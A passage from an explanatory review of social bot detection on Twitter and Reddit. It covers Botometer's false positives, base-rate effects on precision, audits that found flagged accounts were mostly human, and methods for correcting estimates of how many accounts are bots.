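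More researchers now test for transfer, though the scores can be hard to interpret. *BotSSCL* (2024) reports an F1 score of about 67% on the leave-one-botnet-out test and presents this as evidence that the method generalises well. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are. But if half of the accounts in a collection are bots, a program that labels every account a bot has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which also gives an F1 of 67%. Without the balanced accuracy or the share of bots, a score of 67% may show very little about how well a method transfers.

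The most thorough recent attempt is by Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*. They trained a detector on 13 older collections and tested it on two later ones, TwiBot-20 and Fox-2023, a collection of bots that use language models. The method has three main parts:

1. It turns each account into a short text of the same form, whichever collection the account comes from. One language model summarises the account's posts by theme, mood, style and purpose, and a smaller one learns to classify the result.
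2. While the detector learns to separate bots from humans, a second program tries to guess which collection each account came from. Training rewards the detector for making those guesses fail, so that it relies less on clues like the earthquake.
3. Training also pushes the detector to treat bots from different collections as similar to each other, and likewise for humans.

The detector was 80% accurate on TwiBot-20 and 96% on Fox-2023. Most of the other methods the researchers tried did considerably worse. Asking GPT-5.4-nano, a small general-purpose language model, whether each account was a bot gave accuracies of 48% and 40%. Removing the two steps that make the detector less likely to learn the peculiarities of a collection lowered its accuracy only to 77% and 94%.

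The result on Fox-2023 is impressive, since the older collections contained no bots of that kind. The result on TwiBot-20 is less impressive, because Hays and colleagues got 82% there by checking only whether an account was verified. Their decision tree had an advantage, since it was trained on TwiBot-20 itself. But Qiao and colleagues' training data included a collection of verified celebrities, all labelled human, so their detector may also have learned to treat verified accounts as human. If so, some of its success on TwiBot-20 comes from a clue that the two collections share, which may not help with an ordinary person such as the retired teacher.

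Many researchers still work with old data. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, from June 2026, used English-language Twitter accounts collected in 2017 and 2018. It altered the data to imitate bots run by language models because its authors knew of no public, hand-labeled collection of confirmed bots of this kind, evidently not counting Fox-2023.

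## How many of the accounts flagged as bots are human?

A detector can flag more people than bots even if its error rates carry over perfectly to new accounts. At its most accurate threshold, Varol and colleagues' 2017 classifier flagged 89% of bots and 15% of humans. If it were run on 1,000 new accounts with the same error rates, the result would depend on how many of them were bots:

| Prevalence | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Precision |
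|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 134 of 150 | 128 of 850 | 51% |
| 5% | 45 of 50 | 143 of 950 | 24% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 149 of 990 | 6% |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows. Precision falls because there are fewer bots to find and slightly more people to flag by mistake. If p is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

For 90% of flagged accounts to be bots at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.5% if one account in twenty is a bot, and about 0.1% if one in a hundred is. Raising the threshold may not achieve this, because it also lowers recall.

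### Scoring 4,134 accounts every day

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on accounts that they thought anyone could classify as human or bot. The humans were 516 members of the German parliament and 502 members of the US Congress. The bots were 27 accounts that tweeted in German and 928 others, most of them from Botwiki, a website that collects creative and interesting bots. They added 2,161 accounts that Varol and colleagues had labelled, which were also part of Botometer's training data. From 3 March to 2 June 2019, they requested a daily score for every account from Botometer version 3.

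The AUC for all the accounts together was 0.85. AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, so it doesn't show how many flagged accounts would be human on Twitter, where bots are much rarer than the 40% in this set. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser therefore drew 100,000 accounts from the same set, with repeats, so that 15% were bots. They used a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study of a German election had chosen in order to be cautious.

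Botometer found about 3,000 of the 15,000 bots, a recall of 20%. It also flagged about 2,100 humans, so its precision was 59%. The false positive rate was only 2.5%, but two in five of the flagged accounts were human because Botometer found so few bots. When the researchers combined only the German politicians with the 928 bots, precision fell to 24% and recall to 10%.

The second result comes from an artificial mixture, since no real debate consists of German politicians and mostly English-language bots. The low recall is also weak evidence of how well Botometer detects disguised bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser argue that openly labelled bots should be easy to detect. A person can read "I am a bot" in the profile, but Botometer compares an account's features with those of its training accounts, and a bot that posts poems may have little in common with a spammer. The false positives are harder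 to excuse, because the politicians were certainly people.

Botometer did much better on the American politicians, with an AUC of 0.93, but its training data may have included their accounts. When Gallwitz and Kreil, critics of bot research who wrote *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, tested the members of Congress on Twitter in April 2018, 47% scored above 0.5. In May 2019, only 0.4% did. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that Botometer's makers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans.

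An account's classification could also depend on the day it was scored. Over the three months, 27.2% of the 928 bots scored above 0.76 on some days and below it on others, as did 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones. Comparing two randomly chosen days would show fewer changes, because an account near the threshold needs only one unusual day in about ninety to be counted here. Even so, a study that scores its accounts only once may be hard to repeat.

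### Who was following the German parties?

The threshold of 0.76 came from Keller and Klinger (2019), who had used Botometer on the Twitter followers of seven German parties around the 2017 federal election. They reported that the share of bots rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the campaign; 9.9% would be about 83,000 of the 838,026 followers. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, Keller and Klinger did not share their data and could not provide a credible example of a bot when asked.

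Gallwitz and Kreil therefore repeated the study in May 2019. They found 521,991 followers who had tweeted at least once, and Botometer gave 270,572 of them, or 51.8%, a score above the threshold. They sorted these accounts by score and inspected every 2,500th by hand, 109 in total. They looked at when each account posted, which apps it used, what it wrote and how it interacted with other users, and concluded that none of the 109 was a bot.

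This is strong evidence that Botometer was failing on party followers in 2019, but weaker evidence about the accounts Keller and Klinger had counted. Even if all 83,000 were still following the parties and still scored above 0.76, they would make up less than a third of the accounts that Botometer flagged in 2019. Most of the accounts in the new sample were therefore probably not among the original 9.9%. The fivefold increase still casts doubt on the original figure, because a change in the tool is a much more likely explanation than the arrival of hundreds of thousands of bots while the total number of followers fell.

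Gallwitz and Kreil say that the best guess for the number of social bots among the followers is zero. A sample of 109 accounts cannot establish that. If 2.7% of the flagged accounts (about 7,300) had been bots, the sample would still have had a 5% chance of containing none.

### The "vaccine bots"

The second audit used a list of bots compiled by Dunn and colleagues, the only team that gave Gallwitz and Kreil the data they needed. Dunn's team had studied the vaccine tweets that 53,188 American Twitter users could have seen from 2017 to 2019, and whether bots had posted them. Botometer scored the 5.1 million accounts that posted the tweets, and 197,971 of them, just under 4%, exceeded a threshold of 0.5.

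Gallwitz and Kreil picked every 1,500th account on the list, 132 in total. Eleven no longer existed. Of the other 121, they judged 116 to be human-operated, with no sign of automation. Many account holders used their real names, and Gallwitz and Kreil compared photos and searched LinkedIn and employers' websites to confirm their identities. The account holders included a paediatric nurse practitioner in New York, a trauma surgery specialist at a veterans' hospital and a former director at the World Health Organization. Some accounts belonged to organisations, such as the Canadian Academy of the History of Pharmacy. Others had barely mentioned vaccines. At least two were in the study because the word "vaccinations" appeared in an appeal they had retweeted for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever.

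The remaining five accounts used some automation. One posted research jobs, another posted links about pit bulls, and a third retweeted anything with the hashtag "GreenEnergy". None of the five used automation to spread criticism of vaccines.

Twitter may have suspended some of the eleven missing accounts for being bots. Even if all eleven were bots, the total would be 16 of the 132 flagged accounts, or 12%, and most of the accounts would still have been human.

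The audit is also a real example of the base-rate problem. Botometer's false positive rate in this study was only about 4%, unless a great many of the unflagged accounts were bots. Among five million people, even a 4% rate produces about 200,000 false positives, roughly the number of accounts Botometer flagged.

The false positives did not overturn the study's conclusion. The University of Sydney, which led the research, reported in *Influence of bots on spreading vaccine information not as big as you think* (2020) that only a small fraction of the information from bots reached active users. The median user could have seen 757 tweets about vaccines, none from a flagged account. If most of the flagged accounts were people, bots reached even fewer users than Dunn and colleagues thought, as long as Botometer had not missed many other bots. The same errors would have been far more damaging to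 a study that claimed bots were widespread.

### Why people get high scores

More than 20% of the flagged party followers had tweeted only once. One was a woman who had used her only tweet, in 2017, to ask Microsoft for help with her account. Gallwitz and Kreil reproduced this error by creating a new account and posting a single tweet. Botometer gave the account a score close to the maximum, probably because many of its features describe patterns across posts, such as the time between them, which can't be measured from a single post.

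Accounts that had not posted for months or years also tended to score high, even though people usually imagine bots as extremely active. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser likewise found that most of the politicians Botometer wrongly flagged had barely tweeted during the study. Botometer's website later carried a warning that the score of an inactive account might be inaccurate.

Inactivity probably explains much of the difference between the two audits. At a threshold of 0.5, Botometer flagged 67% of the party followers but less than 4% of the accounts that tweeted about vaccines. Anyone can follow a party and never post again, whereas every account in the vaccine study had tweeted about vaccines at least once during the study period. A researcher could avoid many false positives by leaving out accounts with few or old posts, but this would also leave out many fake followers, since people who run accounts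 only to follow others have little reason to post from them.

A third group had posted through other apps. A local branch of Germany's conservative party, the CDU, often shared posts from its Facebook and Instagram pages on Twitter. Six other followers had tweeted from mobile games, which often reward players for advertising their progress. These posts look automated because software writes or formats them, even though a person chooses to share them. The retired teacher's scheduled articles could raise her score in the same way, although her scheduling service automates more than a "share" button does.

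Gallwitz and Kreil also blame mislabelled training data for some of the errors. The error rate varied between groups. In May 2019, Botometer misclassified 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists, 21.9% of UN Women staff and 35.9% of staff at the German news agency dpa. In January 2021, it gave @POTUS, the newly inaugurated President Biden's official account, a score of 3.2 out of 5.

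### What an inspection can miss

The two audits measured only precision, the share of flagged accounts that were actually bots. Gallwitz and Kreil didn't inspect any accounts that Botometer had classed as human, so they could not tell how many bots it had missed. They tested this separately on known bots, and Botometer mistook 36% of those on a list from the magazine *New Scientist* and 60.7% of those in a collection from Botwiki for humans.

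An account can also fool the person who inspects it, as most of the social spambots fooled the paid workers in Cresci's 2017 test. Gallwitz and Kreil were more thorough than those workers, and they are very unlikely to be wrong about an account they matched to a named surgeon with a hospital web page. But an inspector has almost nothing to judge in an account with one tweet. A bought follower with one harmless post would look much like the woman who wrote to Microsoft, so the sample of party followers is the less certain of the two.

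The auditors also knew that every account they inspected had a high score, and they expected to find people. A better design would mix flagged and unflagged accounts and hide the scores from the auditors. Gallwitz and Kreil did publish both lists of accounts with their comments, so others can check their judgements. Few of the studies they criticise allow such checks.

Researchers can be certain that an account is a bot only if they built it themselves. Grimme, Assenmacher and Adam did this for a 2018 paper, creating some accounts that were fully automated and some that mixed automation with human activity. According to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, Botometer failed to classify either kind accurately, and its scores changed over time. Researchers' bots may differ from a political operator's, but an operator who wants to stay hidden has at least as much reason to imitate people well.

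### Studies that checked before they counted

He, He and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in *Why do people oppose mask wearing?*, a study of American tweets about face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they wanted to remove tweets from bots. Two of the researchers reviewed the profiles, past tweets and interactions of 500 randomly sampled users and found no bots. Botometer flagged 29 of the 500, many of whom simply tweeted a lot.

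This check also covered unflagged accounts, so it avoids one of the gaps in Gallwitz and Kreil's audits. However, the study included only tweets with a location attached, which about 1–2% of Twitter users allow. People who run bots have little reason to reveal their location, so bots may have been rarer in this sample than in the debate as a whole.

In *Winds of Change*, Poddar, Mondal and colleagues (2021) studied 675 Twitter users who had changed their minds about vaccines. Version 4 of Botometer gave 68 of them a score of 0.5 or more. When the researchers checked these accounts, they found only one that was automated, which shared articles from a personal blog. They kept the other 674 users. Removing all 68 would have cut the sample by about a tenth.

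Researchers also test detectors by comparing them with each other. *Bot, or not?* (Martini, Samula and colleagues, 2021) compared three detection methods on five political debates. Keller and Klinger, whose count of party followers Gallwitz and Kreil had attacked, were co-authors. Cresci and colleagues cite the paper as a warning that different detectors classify accounts inconsistently.

Comparing two detectors can reveal errors without anyone labelling accounts. Suppose each detector flags 100 of the same 1,000 accounts, but only 20 accounts are on both lists. They disagree about the other 160 flagged accounts. If both are meant to detect the same thing, one of them is wrong about each of the 160, so at least one detector has made 80 or more mistakes. The comparison doesn't show which one, and if one is meant to detect automation and the other unusually high activity, both could be right.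 Detectors can also agree and be wrong, because many learned from the same labelled accounts and may make the same mistakes.

### How Botometer's makers replied

Botometer's makers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then inspected the accounts of all 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76. They found only one whose activity could explain the score, a woman who had set up her account so that all her Facebook posts also appeared on Twitter.

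The makers also trained version 4 on Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's politician and bot accounts, according to *Social Bots: Detection and Challenges*. This was a sensible way to improve the tool, but it means that those accounts can't be used for a fair test of version 4. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that the new version performs better overall, but they say that it still has too little training data in other languages, may still give unstable scores, and leaves unclear what type of bot it identifies.

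The two sides disagree more seriously about how to use the scores. Botometer's makers recommend comparing the scores of whole groups instead of counting the accounts above a threshold. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against group comparisons too, because they found that groups made up only of humans can have quite different score distributions.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser have the better argument when the groups differ in language, profession or activity. The staff of dpa were three times as likely as Nobel laureates to score as bots, so comparing their scores would wrongly suggest that German news staff automate more of their tweets. The makers' advice is safer for two similar groups, such as supporters of rival parties who tweet in the same language and about equally often. Even then, a researcher would have to inspect some accounts to see whether the detector makes the same mistakes in both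 groups.

### Is all the research useless?

Gallwitz and Kreil criticize more than Botometer's error rate. They say readers should ignore any claim about the prevalence or influence of social bots that comes without a list of accounts, and that they have not seen a single credible example of a malicious bot that poses as a person to manipulate public opinion. They also consider the usual way of counting bots circular, because researchers must already assume how common bots are when they choose the threshold.

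The claim about examples is too strong, because the Rome bots posed as people and tried to make a politician look popular, even if they may not have been very sinister. The audits do show that a high Botometer score is poor evidence that an account belongs to such an operation.

The main reply is *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, by Cresci and colleagues. Yang and Menczer of the Botometer team joined as co-authors for the 2025 journal version. Cresci and colleagues agree that bot detection is far from solved and that no detector finds every kind of bot, but they think critics often blame a detector for failing at a task it was not designed for. A detector that looks for synchronised retweets, for example, would probably miss accounts that only follow people.

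They also say that anyone checking a detector's results should use the detector's definition of a bot. Gallwitz and Kreil looked only for malicious accounts that pretend to be human, whereas Botometer's training data also included openly labelled bots and partly automated accounts. But even if every account with any automation counts as a bot, the number of correctly flagged accounts in the vaccine study rises only from none to five of 121 (4%).

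Besides the studies whose suspected bots matched platforms' own removals, Cresci and colleagues note that platforms have used academic detectors to remove large numbers of malicious accounts, and have removed accounts that researchers reported. These removals are good evidence that some detectors have found real campaigns. Cresci and colleagues also mention an alert about social media and investment fraud that the SEC issued in 2014, after early studies of bots, but it shows only that a regulator took the subject seriously. Neither the removals nor the alert supports running Botometer on a million accounts and reporting how many score above a threshold.

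The two sides are closer on checking labels by hand than their language suggests. Cresci and colleagues write that some of a detector's labels should always be checked by hand "rather than accepted at face value", even when the detector is well known. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what to do with studies that did not check any.

### What a false positive costs

When researchers mistake a person for a bot, they treat that person's opinions as fake. The person usually never finds out, because few studies publish their lists of flagged accounts. In the sample from the vaccine study, the people misclassified in this way included doctors and public health workers, whose views are needed in a debate about vaccines. A researcher who then described what "vaccine bots" talk about would largely have been describing these professionals.

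A person wrongly flagged as a bot may lose their account if the platform acts on the mistake. X's liveness checks at least give wrongly suspected users a way to prove that they are human. In an argument, people can also use an opponent's high bot score as an excuse to ignore what they say. The retired teacher would have trouble defending herself, because nobody could tell her which of more than a thousand features had raised her score.

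The harm false positives do to a study depends on what the researcher does with the flagged accounts. Counting them all as bots inflates the number of bots. Removing them can bias the results, because the people wrongly flagged are not a random sample. For this reason, He and colleagues decided not to remove the accounts that Botometer had flagged. If people who strongly oppose masks tweet more than others, and the detector flags people who tweet a lot, removing the flagged accounts would make opposition look weaker than it was.

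Unequal error rates can make two groups appear to have different shares of bots when they don't. Suppose 2% of the accounts on each side of a debate are bots and a detector finds half of them, but it wrongly flags 5% of the humans on one side and 10% on the other. It would flag about 6% of the first group and 11% of the second. A newspaper could then report that the share of bots was nearly twice as high on one side.

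### What a study should check

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser say that researchers who report a number of bots should, if possible, inspect every flagged account by hand. If there are too many, they should inspect a random sample large enough to be informative. If half of a sample of 100 flagged accounts turn out to be bots, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. When the data include several languages or topics, researchers should sample from each, since a detector that works on English tweets may fail on German ones.

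The sample should also include accounts that the detector did not flag. Suppose a detector flags 500 of 10,000 accounts. If only 2% of the other 9,500 are bots, it has missed 190 bots, and checking the flagged accounts would not reveal them. Bots are rare among unflagged accounts, so a researcher usually has to check several hundred of these accounts to get even a rough estimate of how many bots were missed.

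Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend reporting Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance. In the mask study, for example, Botometer and the two researchers agreed about 471 of the 500 users, or 94%, even though every account Botometer flagged was human. Alpha for these figures is slightly below zero, meaning the agreement was no better than chance.

In their checklist, Cresci and colleagues also recommend that researchers state their definition of a bot, apply it when they inspect accounts, and describe how they inspected them. Researchers should repeat the analysis with different thresholds and consider using more than one detector. They should also publish the accounts and scores, or describe the data in detail if privacy rules prevent this.

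Publishing the list of flagged accounts is the best way to let others find mistakes, as Gallwitz and Kreil did with Dunn's data, but it also labels people as bots by name. If the detector is as inaccurate as the audits suggest, most of those labels will be false. Giving the list privately to other researchers, as Dunn did, lets them check it without publicly naming anyone.

People checking accounts by hand still can't detect a bot that imitates a person well enough, so a study that passes all these tests shows mainly that its flagged accounts are not ordinary people. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's advice to repeat the scoring over time has also become hard to follow since Botometer stopped scoring accounts live.

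## Can a classifier count the bots on a platform?

A classifier can mislabel many accounts and still give the right share of bots, as long as it wrongly flags as many humans as it misses bots. These errors seldom cancel out when bots are rare. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged almost 190 of 1,000 accounts, but only 50 of the 1,000 were bots.

### Where "9–15%" came from

The best-known estimate is that 9–15% of active English-language Twitter accounts were bots. Varol and colleagues made it by running their 2017 classifier on 14 million accounts. They drew these accounts from a stream of about a tenth of all public tweets and kept only those with at least 200 tweets in total and 90 during the three-month study. The estimate therefore leaves out the many accounts that rarely or never post.

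To turn scores into a count, Varol and colleagues tried different thresholds on labelled accounts, kept the most accurate one, and calculated the share of the 14 million accounts that scored above it. They repeated this with several versions of the classifier. The version trained only on the old honeypot bots gave 9%, and the version trained only on the newly annotated accounts gave up to 15%. Versions trained on a mixture of the two fell in between. The researchers think the honeypot version gave the lower figure because it was trained on crude bots and missed newer ones.

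The range shows how much the count changes with the training data. It is not a margin of error, and the true share could lie outside it. Varol and colleagues say that even 15% may be too low, since their annotators could have missed very sophisticated bots. The count could also be too high. They estimated that the honeypot version classified 86% of the 14 million accounts correctly and 14% incorrectly. If that error rate also held at the threshold they used for counting, and the classifier flagged 9% of accounts, the true share could be as low as 5% (if every flagged account was human) or as high as 23% (if none was).

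### Does choosing a threshold assume the answer?

In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil call this way of counting "a textbook example of circular reasoning". A classifier makes the fewest mistakes if it labels an account with features x a bot whenever

P(bot) × P(x | bot) > P(human) × P(x | human)

P(bot) is the proportion of accounts that are bots. Raising the threshold has the same effect as assuming a lower P(bot), so a researcher would need to know how common bots are before choosing the threshold used to estimate it. Someone who expects many bots will pick a low threshold and find many. Gallwitz and Kreil compare this to adjusting a bedridden patient's blood pressure reading by tilting the bed.

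The invented detector from the beginning, with its 20 bots and 80 humans, shows that they have a point. Suppose a researcher chooses the most accurate threshold on another set of labelled accounts, where bots and humans have the same spread of scores as before. The best threshold is 0.5 if half of those accounts are bots, but 0.7 if only one in twenty is. In the original 100 accounts, a threshold of 0.5 flags 24 and a threshold of 0.7 flags 12. The researcher would report 24% or 12% depending on the mix of accounts in the labelled data, when the true share is 20%.

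### Correcting the count

There is a way out, and it is a standard one. The flagged accounts are the bots that the detector caught plus the humans it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

At a threshold of 0.5, the invented detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 24% of accounts, so the true share of bots is (24 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 20%. At 0.7, recall is 50%, the false positive rate is 2.5%, and the detector flags 12% of accounts, so the estimate is (12 − 2.5) / (50 − 2.5), which is also 20%. A badly chosen threshold makes the corrected estimate less precise, but it doesn't add an assumption about prevalence.

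The circularity argument therefore holds for raw counts but not for corrected ones. Gallwitz and Kreil direct it at "unvalidated classification results", although they also see little hope of Botometer or similar tools being of any use for estimating prevalence.

In practice they may not be far wrong, because the correction needs very accurate error rates. Here is what happens when a detector flags 18.7% of accounts:

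| False positive rate | Recall | Corrected share of bots |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 89% | 5.0% |
| 12% | 89% | 8.7% |
| 18% | 89% | 1.0% |
| 15% | 55% | 9.3% |

The top row uses the error rates that Varol and colleagues measured. If the false positive rate is instead 12%, the estimate rises by almost three-quarters, and if it is 18%, the estimate falls almost to zero. Recall matters much less when bots are rare. It has to drop to 55%, the average that Echeverría and colleagues found for unfamiliar botnets, to have about as much effect as a change of three percentage points in the false positive rate.

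A three-point error in the false positive rate is small. When a rate of 15% is measured on 1,000 labelled humans, chance alone gives it a margin of error of about two points either way, so an estimate that 5% of accounts are bots could be anywhere between 2% and 8%. Botometer's false positive rates for different groups of people, such as Nobel laureates and dpa staff, differed by far more than these few points.

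The formula also shows that these error rates don't fit the 14 million accounts. With a false positive rate of 15%, the corrected share of bots is zero if 15% of accounts are flagged, and below zero, which is impossible, if 9% are flagged. This is probably because Varol and colleagues labelled equal numbers of accounts from each tenth of the scale. People with high scores were therefore much more common in the labelled sample than on Twitter, which made the false positive rate too high for Twitter as a whole.

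They could have estimated the number of bots without a threshold. They knew how many of the 14 million accounts fell into each tenth of the scale, and they had labels for a random sample from each. They could have multiplied the number of accounts in each tenth by the share of its sample labelled as bots, then added up the results.

### What has to be known first

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, recommend roughly this procedure for any ready-made classifier, and mention Botometer as an example. They tested it on simulated data in which 20% of 20,000 items were positive (for example, bots). They labelled up to 200 items from each tenth of the classifier's score range, estimated how likely an item was to be positive at each score, and applied those estimates to the whole set. This gave an estimate of 20.4% positive, while adding up the raw scores as if they were probabilities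 gave 39.7%.

A plain random sample with reliable labels would also give an unbiased estimate, without a classifier. With a classifier, the same number of labels gives a narrower margin of error, because it shows where the rare cases are likely to be. It also lets a researcher estimate the share of bots in other months or debates without labelling more accounts.

The correction formula assumes that the detector's recall and false positive rate are the same in the new data as in the old, and that only the share of bots changes. An alternative is to assume that an account with a given score, such as 0.6, is as likely to be a bot in the new data as in the old. When the share of bots changes, the two assumptions generally lead to different estimates, and choosing the wrong one can produce large errors if the classifier is weak. In one of Wu and Resnick's simulations, the estimate was 24% when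 the true share was 60%. In another, it was 98% when the true share was 33%. With a strong classifier, the wrong assumption gave estimates of 53% and 63% when the true share was about 60%.

For bots, the assumption behind the formula seems the more natural one, since the software causes the account to post regularly. But the assumption fails when the new debate attracts a different sort of bot or person, and the tests on unfamiliar collections suggest that this happens very often.

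A classifier can help to count bots if the researcher has defined what a bot is, decided which accounts to count, and labelled a random sample of those accounts. The sample must be large enough that the margin of error on the false positive rate is much smaller than the share of bots the researcher expects to find. The labels must also be accurate, because if the labellers miss half of the bots, the corrected estimate will miss them too.

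### Twitter and Elon Musk

In April 2022, Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion. Twitter had told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users". Musk questioned the figure, put the deal on hold in May, and declared it terminated in July. Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase.

A monetizable daily active user is an account that logs in and uses Twitter on a given day, so a person with two active accounts counts twice. Twitter reported an average of 237.8 million of them for the second quarter of 2022. *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* (Varol, 2022) describes the measure as covering accounts that access Twitter through its website. By that description, the count would probably exclude bots that post only through the API and dormant accounts that someone might later use.

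Twitter based its estimate on human review, not a classifier. In a letter, Twitter (2022) told the SEC that staff reviewed thousands of randomly chosen daily users every quarter. Several trained reviewers judged each account separately, using private data such as contact details and how the account had registered, and counted it as "false" or "spam" if it broke the company's rules on spam and platform manipulation. Twitter had already excluded the accounts it knew to be spam, so the 5% covered only spam accounts it had not already identified.

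Twitter was counting false or spam accounts, which are not the same as bots. Its count would leave out an openly labelled bot that follows the rules but include a person who spams by hand. The retired teacher would have counted as a genuine user even if Botometer gave her a high score, because scheduling articles breaks no rule.

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Twitter v. Musk* (2022) reproduces both sides' arguments. Musk's lawyers complained that Twitter looked at only 100 accounts a day, less than 0.00005% of its daily users. Twitter correctly called this objection "an elementary statistical error". The precision of a random sample depends on the number of accounts sampled and hardly at all on the total number of users. Sampling 100 accounts a day gives about 9,000 a quarter, so an estimate of 5% would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point.

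Musk's lawyers had a better point when they said that Twitter's executives could not explain how the company selected the accounts or what criteria the reviewers applied. Twitter denied this and said it had explained both. The criteria matter because the margin of error covers only the chance involved in sampling, not the reviewers' mistakes. If the reviewers recognised only half of the false accounts, a reported 5% would mean 10%, and a larger sample would not correct the error. Nobody outside the company could check the reviewers' judgements, because the reviewers relied on private data.

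Musk's side also made its own estimate using Botometer. It said that in early July a third of "visible" accounts may have been false or spam, and that these accounts made up at least 10% of all daily users. A third of visible accounts would equal 10% of daily users if visible accounts were about 30% of daily users and every other account was genuine, which is presumably why the lawyers called 10% a conservative floor. Twitter replied that Musk had not measured the same thing as Twitter or used the same data, and that Botometer had labeled his own account a likely bot.

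Without error rates for those accounts, the third flagged as bots is not a reliable estimate of how many were bots. If the classifier had a recall of 89% and a false positive rate of 15%, about 25% of the accounts would be bots. With the same recall and a false positive rate of 30%, about 6% would be. Yang and Menczer (2022), two of Botometer's makers, had already argued in May, in *How many bots are on Twitter?*, that the question was difficult to answer and missed the point.

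In August, according to Fortune (2022), Musk challenged Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, to a public debate on the percentage of bots, and ran a Twitter poll on whether fewer than 5% of daily users were fake. He bought the company in October, before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on the figure. A trial might not have settled it, because the merger agreement did not mention spam accounts, and Twitter argued that Musk could withdraw only if its filings were misleading and the error had a "material adverse effect" on the company. The company has been private since the sale and no longer has to publish such estimates for shareholders.

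### A share of what?

Estimates of the number of bots can differ widely without contradicting each other. In 2018 the Pew Research Center reported that suspected bots had posted 66% of the links on Twitter to popular websites. For news and current affairs, Pew examined 379,841 links to 925 sites, tweeted between 27 July and 11 September 2017, and the share was also 66%. For sites that compile stories from elsewhere, it was 89%. The 500 most active suspected bots posted 22% of the links to news sites, while the 500 most active humans posted about 6% (Pew figures quoted in Ferrara, 2022, *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*).

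Bots can post two-thirds of the links on Twitter while making up a small share of its accounts, if each bot posts far more links than other accounts do. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accounts are bots that each post 40 links, while the other 950 post one link each. The bots are 5% of the accounts and post 68% of the links.

False positives also distort a count of links more than a count of accounts. Detectors tend to flag people who post a lot, and the many links each of them posts are then counted as bot links. The error rates for accounts can't correct this, because a detector that flags 5% of humans may well be flagging the 5% who post a third of all human links. Many of the correctly flagged accounts would also be harmless, such as those of newspapers that automatically tweet their own articles.

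Ferrara lists Pew's figure alongside six other studies and concludes that about 12.5% of all Twitter accounts engage in spam, give or take two points. But none of the studies of accounts behind this average drew its sample from all Twitter accounts. One covers active English-language accounts, another the people who tweeted about the 2018 US midterms, and another those who helped spread leaked emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign in France.

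*Just Another Day on Twitter* (2023) came closer to covering the whole platform by using every tweet from a 24-hour period. Nearly 20% of the 40 million active accounts scored above 0.5 on BotometerLite. This count is uncorrected, and BotometerLite did little better than guessing on one of its own outside tests. According to the paper, only complete access to Twitter's internal database would allow a fair assessment.

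*BotPercent* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2023) combined several kinds of detector, trained them on more than 1.2 million accounts, and calibrated the scores to behave more like probabilities. On ten test communities in which half the accounts were bots, its estimates were too high by 3.9% on average, compared with an error of 23.8% without calibration. However, the test communities came from TwiBot-22, whose labels came partly from older detectors, so part of this accuracy may reflect agreement with those detectors.

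Tan and colleagues then estimated that 8–14% of the users who liked, retweeted or commented on two of Musk's polls were bots, and suggested that bots could have changed the outcome of both. In the poll on whether to let Donald Trump back on Twitter, the winning side got 51.8%, so 8% would have been enough if most of the bots voted the same way. In the poll on whether Musk should step down as chief executive, 57.5% voted yes. Even if 14% of the voters had been bots and all of them had voted yes, the human vote would still have been yes, by 43.5% to 42.5% of all votes cast. They also had no data on who voted, and a bot that retweets a poll has not necessarily voted in it.

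These are the main estimates for Twitter, with what each one counted:

| Estimate | What counted as a bot | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varol and colleagues | Score above the most accurate threshold | Active English-language accounts, from October 2015 | 9–15% |
| Pew | Suspected automation | Links to popular websites, 2017 | 66% |
| Twitter | Breaking the spam rules, in the reviewers' judgement | Accounts that log in on a given day, late 2021 | Under 5% |
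| Musk's side | High Botometer score | "Visible" accounts, July 2022 | One-third |
| *Just Another Day on Twitter* | BotometerLite score above 0.5 | Accounts active within 24 hours | Nearly 20% |
| Tan and colleagues | Verdict of several calibrated detectors | Users who reacted to two polls, late 2022 | 8–14% |

Researchers can identify bots on Reddit without a classifier because users keep lists of them. Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, used two websites that collect replies of "good bot" and "bad bot" as votes, and kept the 3,389 accounts with at least ten votes. This method probably produces few false positives, but it counts known bots and doesn't show what share of all accounts are bots. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they undercount covert, malicious bots, which may delete their accounts before ten people have voted on them.

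Their counts still show that the number of active bots peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and was already falling in early 2022, more than a year before Reddit began charging for its API. Some of the later decline may come from the lists, since one of the two websites stopped in 2023 and newer bots have had less time to collect votes. The number of comments by bots also fell, but only if the count leaves out AutoModerator, Reddit's official moderation bot. That account has posted more than 600 million comments and now comments about ten times as much as all the other bots on the list combined.

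## Can accounts run by language models still be detected?

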